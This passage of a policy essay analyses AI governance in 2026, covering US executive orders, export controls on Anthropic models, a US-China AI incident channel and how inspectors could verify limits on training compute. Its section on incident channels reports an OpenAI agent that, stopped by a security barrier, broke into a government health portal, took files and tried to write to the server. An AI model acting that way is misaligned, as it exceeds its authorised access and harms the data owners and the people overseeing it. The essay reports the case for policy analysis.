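At the start of 2026, the US government had very little of this power and did not want more. In March the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. Ferguson notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, had a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher.

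Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws became public in April, changed the discussion. The White House scheduled an executive order for 21 May on reviewing new models, but postponed it at the last moment. According to a Politico report that Ferguson cites, David Sacks, the president's former AI "czar", had opposed the order. Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

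Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that, under the order's central provision, developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may help officials choose those partners. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

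Ten days later the government used compulsion after all. In a letter issued under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to extra safeguards.

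The legal basis was weak. A Harvard Law Review blog essay examines whether the Commerce Department could have classified the models themselves as controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It calls the result arbitrary licensing without tests or thresholds.

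A Chinese official watching this would have learned that Washington can take a model off the market almost overnight. But Washington restricted who may use two finished models, which is a different power from stopping the training of a new one.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in late June to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Tillipman (2026) adds that because companies want federal contracts, the government can use its purchasing to make a voluntary framework compulsory in practice.

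By October the administration still had not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with other governments. Secrecy may suit officials who want room to bargain with each company, but it removes much of the framework's value for deterrence, because China cannot be reassured by a control whose scope it does not know.

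The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, would rather keep testing voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024. The institute warns that later administrations will use any power to withhold approval as a political tool. This is a serious objection to a broad licensing system, but it applies less to a power that officials could use only against the largest training runs, under published criteria and with court review.

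### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the institute's fear more plausible. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers dangerous to military systems.

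In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

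The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, since an army cannot rely on software that its supplier might restrict during a war. But other companies can see from the dispute that they can be punished for stating a limit openly, and a company that fears punishment has less reason to tell officials about a dangerous result. The government's position was also hard to follow, because in the same year it treated Anthropic's models as too risky for the armed forces to buy and too powerful for foreigners to use.

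### A pledge at the White House

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start".

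Seven companies had already made a voluntary pledge at the Biden White House in July 2023. Kissinger and Allison had welcomed it as a significant step, but wanted mandatory safeguards to follow.

Self-regulation can work when someone enforces it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's four conditions for success: independent experts, a penalty for staying out, broad participation, and a regulator, insurer or court to back up the experts' findings. The accord provides for outside evaluators and includes most of the leading American developers. But a company that ignored it would face no definite penalty, and no regulator or court could act on an evaluator's findings.

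### The open letter and Amodei's plan

In July, over 1,100 people at AI companies had already asked for more in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because the request concerned AI research itself, it was closer to MAIM's central concern than the June order was. The signatories could not commit their employers to anything, but they could support a doctrine by reporting secret breaches that executives would prefer to hide.

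Amodei took up the subject in September and published a fuller plan at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Officials could also halt a training run or forbid a release. Amodei argues that only a law would make every company comply.

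This comes closer to what deterrence requires than any other American proposal in 2026, because it would give officials both inside information and the power to stop a project. It would also slow the country that adopted it. If a laboratory produces a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months at most, which would mean four new models in three years instead of six. A Chinese rival that started six months behind and kept its old pace could catch up after two of the longer cycles. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since other research could continue during the wait.

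Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety but would keep the export controls on chips. He rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the plan is meant to make the race safer for the United States while it stays ahead.

Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a powerful industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making many small custom models could not. This is a strong criticism of auditing every model, but it is much weaker against a speed limit on frontier development, because few small businesses could afford to develop frontier models anyway. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry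 about small models, especially those that users can download and modify.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason, which is that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing that race. Karpf agrees that competition between lightly regulated companies is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks and Karpf both suspect Anthropic's motives, though Karpf's argument points towards stronger public control. Their suspicions do not show that the proposed rules are wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the leading company write them.

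Amodei's competitors were moving in a similar direction. On the day the plan appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could exceed people. Laboratories would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. By early December, however, Congress had passed no new law. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which showed that a company can slow down by choice, but nobody else had required it to.

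### China's hold on its companies

China's leaders have more ways to make a company obey. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and many private firms have Communist Party committees. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023, many chatbots have had to pass a security assessment before their developers can offer them to the public.

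Those rules, like the American ones, apply to services for the public. They exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A recursion inside a Chinese laboratory would therefore be exempt, although the party could still intervene if it knew. Chinese companies also compete with one another and publish the weights of many of their models. Beijing could order a company to stop publishing, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

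The difference affects how far each side can trust the other. Beijing could probably enforce a promise more easily than Washington could, but foreigners would find Beijing's promise harder to check, because China has fewer leaks, lawsuits and public resignations. Chinese officials might also assume that Washington directs its laboratories as closely as Beijing could direct its own, and mistake a company's secrecy for government policy.

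### Schmidt and the case for closeness

Eric Schmidt has spent years working in both industry and government. After running Google, he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress and urged closer ties between the armed forces and private industry. He also co-wrote the books with Kissinger and the paper that proposed MAIM, and founded companies that develop military drones. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested directly in several AI start-ups while leading the commission, and that venture funds he had backed made dozens more such investments. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules.

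Schmidt's defenders can reasonably say that governments need advisers who understand the technology, and that most of them have worked in the industry. His experience also makes some of his proposals more practical. Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports his idea for a "no-surprise" treaty, under which countries would not test dangerous systems in secret. A government could honour such a treaty only if its companies told it about their tests.

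Critics are right to worry about the combination of roles, even if each is legal. An adviser with money in military AI may sincerely overestimate a rival's progress, much as well-informed Americans once believed in the missile gap. But financial interest is a poor explanation for MAIM as a whole, because the doctrine would leave data centres exposed to attack, which investors in AI are unlikely to want. Schmidt's advice to strengthen the armed forces with AI deserves more suspicion, because his drone companies stand to gain from it.

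Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make a broader moral case in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska also works there. They argue that Silicon Valley grew on government research money before turning to advertising and consumer apps, and that its engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible. They criticise the Google employees who in 2018 pushed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video.

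Karp and Zamiska make a good point about dependence, because a government that cannot recruit capable engineers will understand neither its own AI systems nor a rival's. But the duty they describe is to build what their own company sells, and gratitude for past research funding doesn't oblige an engineer to work on every weapon that a later government wants. They would leave such choices to elected leaders. Engineers at Anthropic might answer that the restrictions they wanted on surveillance also protected democracy.

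Karp and Zamiska also call for a new Manhattan Project to give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI. A rival might not be able to tell such a project from a national bid for superintelligence, and might sabotage it. Deterrence also requires the government to have information about training and the power to stop it, and closer military cooperation would not by itself provide either. A company could supply every drone and targeting program the Pentagon asked for and still begin a recursion without telling the president.

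## Arms control and crisis communication between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed AI officially since 2024, although neither government fully controls or understands what its own companies are building. By the end of 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit AI development.

### Limits, verification and confidence-building

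People often use "AI arms control" for three kinds of agreement that require very different things of a government.

| | Purpose | Example for AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | To stop states from building something they otherwise could | A ceiling on the compute used in one training run | None agreed |
| Verification | To check that states respect a limit | Inspectors who count chips and examine what they are running | None agreed |
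| Confidence-building measure | To reduce misunderstanding while leaving capabilities alone | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in outline |

The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is hard to place in the table. It goes further than a hotline because it restricts how a state may use AI. But it does not limit what a state may build, and a rival cannot verify it, because a launch ordered by a person looks the same from outside as one ordered by a machine.

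### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance, according to the Chinese state television programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026). The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

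Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear talks for months and had never made such a declaration in public. The agreement required little new from the United States, since a White House memorandum had already barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures. It also doesn't address the danger that worries Shanahan most, that a president could personally decide to launch because an AI system has misread the warning data.

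Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold government talks. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, found few trade deals that mattered much to science and technology, but thought the first steps towards joint institutions were more important than they looked. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the two countries as becoming more pragmatic about AI.

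In September, the weekend before Xi's state visit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. During trade consultations there, Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussion candid and constructive. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that Xi's visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, and China confirmed both the next day.

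### Two versions of the September agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements together. They are nearly identical, but some of the differences are revealing.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
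| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese announcement calls it AI throughout. The difference hardly matters in a press release, since both sides mean AI in general, but it would matter in an emergency if an official had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary chatbot counted as an "SI incident".

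China published its own account of the leaders' conversation. The security scholar Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes it as saying that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". The White House's announcement of the dialogue includes neither statement. China was therefore more willing to state a principle, although its wording would not oblige it to make any specific change.

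Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This arrangement would be separate from the AI channel. Each government would need to know in advance which of the two channels to use if an AI system aboard a warship caused an accident.

### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

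Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour, mostly in friendly terms, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology, though he accepted that parts of it needed careful management. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes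 no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent described a more substantial result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his statement that the leaders agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. This would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to military operations generally. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, and the narrower wording would permit far more automation. "Involved" could also describe an officer who supervises a swarm of drones without approving each attack. Until both governments publish the same wording, the reported agreement is best treated as an American official's account of a conversation.

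It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November, or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. The friendlier tone did not extend to advanced chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to them, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

### Why this is not yet arms control

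Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control and make more sense as confidence-building measures against accidental escalation. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

On this view, the two governments can cooperate while distrusting each other and competing, as long as they share a fear. Lonergan thinks they do. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage the global balance. The United States has similar worries about AI in nuclear decisions. However, China also worries that AI might weaken the Communist Party's hold on power, so it might treat a model that spread banned political material as a serious incident, even though Washington might see this as free speech.

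Her classification is right. The channel was never meant to slow the race, so it should not be dismissed because it will not do so. Nor should it count as progress towards the inspections that *Superintelligence Strategy* wants, because a state can report every accident promptly while hiding its most advanced project. Nothing in the September texts would require a state to reveal how close it was to a recursion.

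Chinese officials have a more basic objection to crisis communication, which they have raised for years about military encounters near their coast. They compare crisis communication to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If a hotline makes American patrols safer, the United States may send more of them. Similarly, a government that expects to explain away an AI accident may connect its AI systems to weapons sooner. The objection has some merit, but it applies equally to the 1963 hotline, which few people now think made the Cold War more dangerous.

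### What an incident channel needs

A channel for incidents is useful only if each side knows when to use it, has someone ready to answer, and has agreed what to do next. In September, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In October, CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood the channel was already running. Yet two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. These accounts can all be true if officials have exchanged contact details but have not yet agreed on rules.

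An incident described by CCTV News shows why the threshold is difficult. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security barrier, found its own way into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government could not have reported the incident to China before August, because OpenAI had not yet found it. A threshold for governments therefore needs a matching duty on companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly to their own government.

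In the other case, a chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and American forces prepared to board the ship, believing it carried nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence report just in time and discovered that an analyst had written it with AI. Nobody outside the US military could have known. Reporting near misses like this would help both countries learn from them, but it would also show a rival where American intelligence was weak, so governments will probably want a reporting threshold that excludes them. A workable first version might cover only military accidents in which AI played a part and AI systems that escape their operator's control and enter the other country's networks.

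The people at each end of a hotline need enough technical knowledge to understand an alert, enough authority to act on it at night, and permission to answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call. The telephones worked in both cases, and a faster line would not change Chinese officials' frequent reluctance to speak before the leadership has settled its position.

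Finally, the two sides have to decide what an alert should contain, since the country receiving it may not believe it. Suppose an American AI agent disrupts a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The United States then reports an accident. If it would send such a message after 90% of real accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story, the officials should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 75%. That may not be enough to prevent retaliation. The alert would be much more believable if it also had to include the agent's access codes and a way to shut it down, because an attacker would seldom give the victim the means to stop the attack. If the United States would send this alert after 90% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the estimate would rise to about 95%.

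The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed design, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The paper proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, and the arrangement would start in phases.

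Godek and Elmgren's main precedent for an AI channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such mechanisms that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow, and offers something to both. The maritime talks have lasted a long time, but China suspended them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. An AI channel would probably be vulnerable to similar protests. It would be safer to let either side cancel the regular meetings while keeping an emergency line open, so that China could protest without losing a way to report an accident.

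Including industry would give the dialogue access to what the companies know, but American and Chinese competitors might suspect each other of trying to learn secrets. The two sides would do better to start by agreeing on definitions, which they can do without disclosing anything about a particular model.

### How inspectors could check a limit

A limit on AI would need far more than a telephone line between the two governments. A hypothetical ban might cover any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip working at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so a run at that threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Huawei's site at Horinger, with capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, could finish it in about 36 days.

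Inspectors would begin by counting chips. They could compare serial numbers with factory records, put seals on the machines, and return to check that none had moved. They would not have to find every chip, because someone with 1,000 hidden H100s would need nearly eight years for the forbidden training run, and someone with 10,000 would need about 290 days. But if a country owned 5 million chips and its records were wrong by 2%, as many as 100,000 could be missing, enough to finish the run in a month. More efficient training methods would make even smaller hidden stocks dangerous.

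Some proposals would have the chips report their own location. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to which only one particular chip can respond, and measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in northern China. This would help to expose smuggling, but it would not show what the chip was doing. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and inspectors would then know only that it had stopped responding.

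Inspectors can use electricity consumption as a second check. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts when busy, so a meter can show whether a supposedly idle data centre is working. It may also suggest the kind of work. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so their power use rises and falls in step, whereas the power used for serving customers follows daily demand. An operator could hide the pattern with batteries or pointless calculations. Much current training also involves letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, which looks a lot like serving customers.

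Inspectors would have to go inside a data center to find out what its chips are computing. Under a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would later hand over a training record meant to explain those fingerprints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat small pieces of the calculation, and check whether the results matched. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

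This method avoids the need to watch every calculation, but it is difficult in practice. Chips need secure software to store the fingerprints, and repeated calculations can give slightly different results even when no one has cheated. Inspectors would also need access to the model and its training data, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. The two countries could repeat the calculations in a sealed facility that reported only whether the records matched, but they would have to agree on who built the facility and whose chips it used.

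Getting both governments to accept monitoring equipment for AI chips may be the hardest part of verification politically. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. A Chinese government that suspects ordinary American chips is unlikely to welcome one designed to report on its owner, and Washington would likewise object to a monitoring device from Huawei. Simple equipment that either side could take apart, such as seals, cameras and power meters, is more likely to be accepted. China is also expanding its own chip industry, so American sales records will cover a shrinking share of the chips it owns.

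Even very intrusive hardware inspections could not show that a laboratory had deleted every copy of a model, or reveal a better algorithm that existed only in a researcher's notes. They are weakest at detecting the intelligence recursion that MAIM is meant to deter, because AI systems doing research spend much of their time reading, writing code and running modest experiments, which may look like the work of a busy software company if inspectors see only the chips. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory's work logs and staff to see how much of the research people still directed.

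A limit on large training runs therefore looks technically feasible with several years of preparation, while a ban on automated research would depend on people inside the laboratories. An agreement can succeed without complete monitoring, which spy satellites did not provide during the Cold War either. Cheating on a dangerous scale must be likely to be discovered in time, which for AI may mean within weeks.

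### Détente or a halt

Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to build a détente around arms control for AI, as the superpowers did with missiles in the 1970s. It would begin with their shared interest in keeping models as capable as Mythos away from everyone else. Nuclear history supports starting there, because Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on stopping other countries from getting the bomb than on reducing their own arsenals. Both governments also have reason to fear a criminal group with an AI system that can break into banks.

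An agreement would burden China more, because Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models, a practice that has won them users around the world. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps better access to chips, which Washington is reducing. Détente in the 1970s also came when the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in strategic weapons. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, and Chinese leaders may not want an agreement that makes the present gap permanent.

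Others would go much further and stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere, and then use it to impose a worldwide halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. Prominent Chinese scientists signed the call, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

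One advantage of a halt over a ceiling is that inspectors do not have to judge whether a particular training run is slightly too large, because no large run is legal. But if the data centres were left intact, a state could expel the inspectors from a site like Horinger and complete the forbidden run in 36 days, perhaps before its rival had decided how to respond. Governments could gain time by removing chips or keeping them in jointly guarded buildings, but they would have to give up much of AI's ordinary use. The case for doing so depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to escape control, and governments that are unsure of this are unlikely to accept that loss.

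Several states could share the work of enforcing a limit or a halt. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chip-making machines, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory, and Taiwan makes the leading chips. Together they could cut off a violator's chip supply without military force. Having more countries monitor compliance would also make cheating riskier. If five intelligence services each had an independent 30% chance of discovering a secret project, at least one would find it about 83% of the time. But these countries depend on the United States for their security, and most of them would hesitate to punish it. China would recognize that such a coalition deterred it much more credibly than it deterred the United States.

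### Chinese suspicion and American refusal

Chinese scientists have endorsed limits on AI that would be important if their government adopted them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao and several colleagues joined Western researchers in declaring that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Hendrycks wants a similar red line. Xi's position is more general. He has repeatedly called for human control, and in Shanghai in July 2026 he asked for shared international rules and technical standards. He has not offered to slow Chinese development, and under China's current five-year plan the country is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

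American officials can suspect that China wants rules mainly to restrain the country that leads in AI. Chinese officials have better evidence for suspecting that the United States wants rules mainly to keep its lead, since it talks about shared risks while tightening its controls on chips. Both suspicions may be correct, but they need not prevent an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the arms control treaties of the 1970s while each was looking for an advantage. Mutual suspicion does make each side unlikely to accept a limit proposed by the other without thorough verification.

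For now, the more immediate obstacle is that the US government does not want a limit. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would block any "globalist regulation" of a technology he considers "almost completely good", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Bessent defends this policy more carefully, arguing that an American lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, and that competition need not interfere with a promise to keep humans in charge of military force, AsiaOne reports.

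Bessent is right that the two are compatible, because neither a hotline nor a rule about human control requires either country to give up an advantage. His argument about cyberattacks is weaker as a reason to refuse every limit. Better American models can help defenders find flaws in their software, but a faster race also gives them less time to fix those flaws. The argument also does not address the fear of losing control of AI, which could happen at the leading laboratory as easily as at its rival.

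## The objection that deterrence puts defence before AI's benefits

Most critics of MAIM ask whether it would keep the peace. Another complaint would stand even if it did, which is that people who think about AI in terms of threats neglect what it could do for the sick, the poor and the badly taught. The complaint combines four claims, and a reader can accept one of them without the others:

1. Deterrence theorists concentrate on threats and treat medicine, education and growth as afterthoughts.
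2. Governments that follow their advice put money and talent into defence and keep more research secret.
3. A standoff that delays superintelligence also delays whatever good it would do.
4. Two great powers make the decisions, and everyone else has to live with the results.

### How AI becomes a security matter

Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders turn an ordinary issue into a question of security. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of 25 speech acts about AI in the United States, defines it as framing the technology in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment.

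The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of theorists who argued in the 1990s that an issue becomes a security matter when people are persuaded to treat it as one. A leader declares that something threatens the nation's survival and asks for powers that normal politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if an audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts the claim. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), audiences are easier to persuade when the threat is abstract, because they have no experience of their own to judge it by. The paper's examples of successful attempts include visa limits on Chinese AI researchers.

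MAIM fits this description well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue openly for viewing AI "through a national security lens". They find comparisons with electricity and the printing press less useful because these leave out the danger. They discuss sabotage as the exceptional measure.

Securitisation does not always favour the armed forces, however. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, which can mean more civilian as well as military AI. In the United States, companies have used the same language to resist regulation. Any rule that might slow a company down is hard to defend once a policy choice becomes a question of national survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what the largest AI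 developers told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI Action Plan, and finds that they had thoroughly adopted the vocabulary of national security.

The theory explains how people come to accept something as a threat, but not whether the threat is real. A leader who warns of an actual invasion is also asking for exceptional powers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and his co-author Allan Dafoe offer a more useful test, which is that a government should treat a technology as strategic when rivalry between states creates harms or benefits that companies and armed forces would ignore if left to themselves. Dependence on Taiwan for chips meets this test, because each buyer saves money by relying on Taiwanese factories while the whole country bears the risk of a blockade. But "AI" also includes things that don't meet it, such as a hospital's scheduling software, so a government that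 declares all of AI a security matter is bound to misjudge much of it.

### What the reviewers complained about

Most reviewers of Kissinger's books on AI complained that he overstated its benefits rather than neglected them. In Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Rotenberg found a "pro-AI bias" in *The Age of AI*. He objected to its suggestion that failing to use an AI that outperforms people may come to seem negligent, and thought it played down discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal sentencing. Joshua Huminski, writing in Diplomatic Courier in November 2021, thought the book was too positive about AI and said too little about lawyers, doctors and bankers who might lose their jobs.

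Gizmodo came closest to making this objection when it remarked that passages on the military, power and China were "abundant". That fairly describes the excerpts it chose, but only one of the book's seven chapters is about security. Others cover online platforms, human identity and discoveries such as a new antibiotic.

Defenders of Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, can reply that it is largely about abundance. The Kirkus review supports this, describing a golden age without poverty or compulsory work and a long section on how people might fill a life of leisure. Daniel Smith, in a review for a Times of Israel blog, reports a proposal to distribute units of the wealth that AI models generate. He also suspects that the authors' interests influence their optimism, and worries that a few people will control a technology that affects everyone. The reply succeeds as a defence of the book but does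 little for deterrence, because a government could share out wealth in this way whether or not it threatened anyone's data centres.

The objection has more force against *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention medical breakthroughs in their introduction, but their chapter on competitiveness is about drones, chip factories, visas for scientists, the legal duties of AI agents, and political stability. They do consider ways for ordinary people to benefit, such as a tax on AI services with rebates. Another idea is to give each citizen a digital key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could use the share or lease it out, so a later government could not simply stop the payments.

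But the measures their appendix lists under a heading about improving "relative power over other states" are the share of advanced chips a country makes at home and the share of its economic output that comes from AI. Neither measures people's health or education. If AI doubled incomes in both the United States and China, about 1.7 billion people would be much better off, but the balance of power between the two countries might not change.

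Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, similarly argue that public debate is so preoccupied with who is winning that basic questions go unasked. But optimists can also distort the debate. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, gives both utopian promises and fears of rogue machines as examples of language that misdirects public concern.

### Money, researchers and secrets

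For fiscal year 2024, the White House asked Congress for about $1.9 billion for civilian AI research, and the Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI. Two years later, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, while the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. The foundation funds much of the country's academic computer science, and Congress kept most of its budget.

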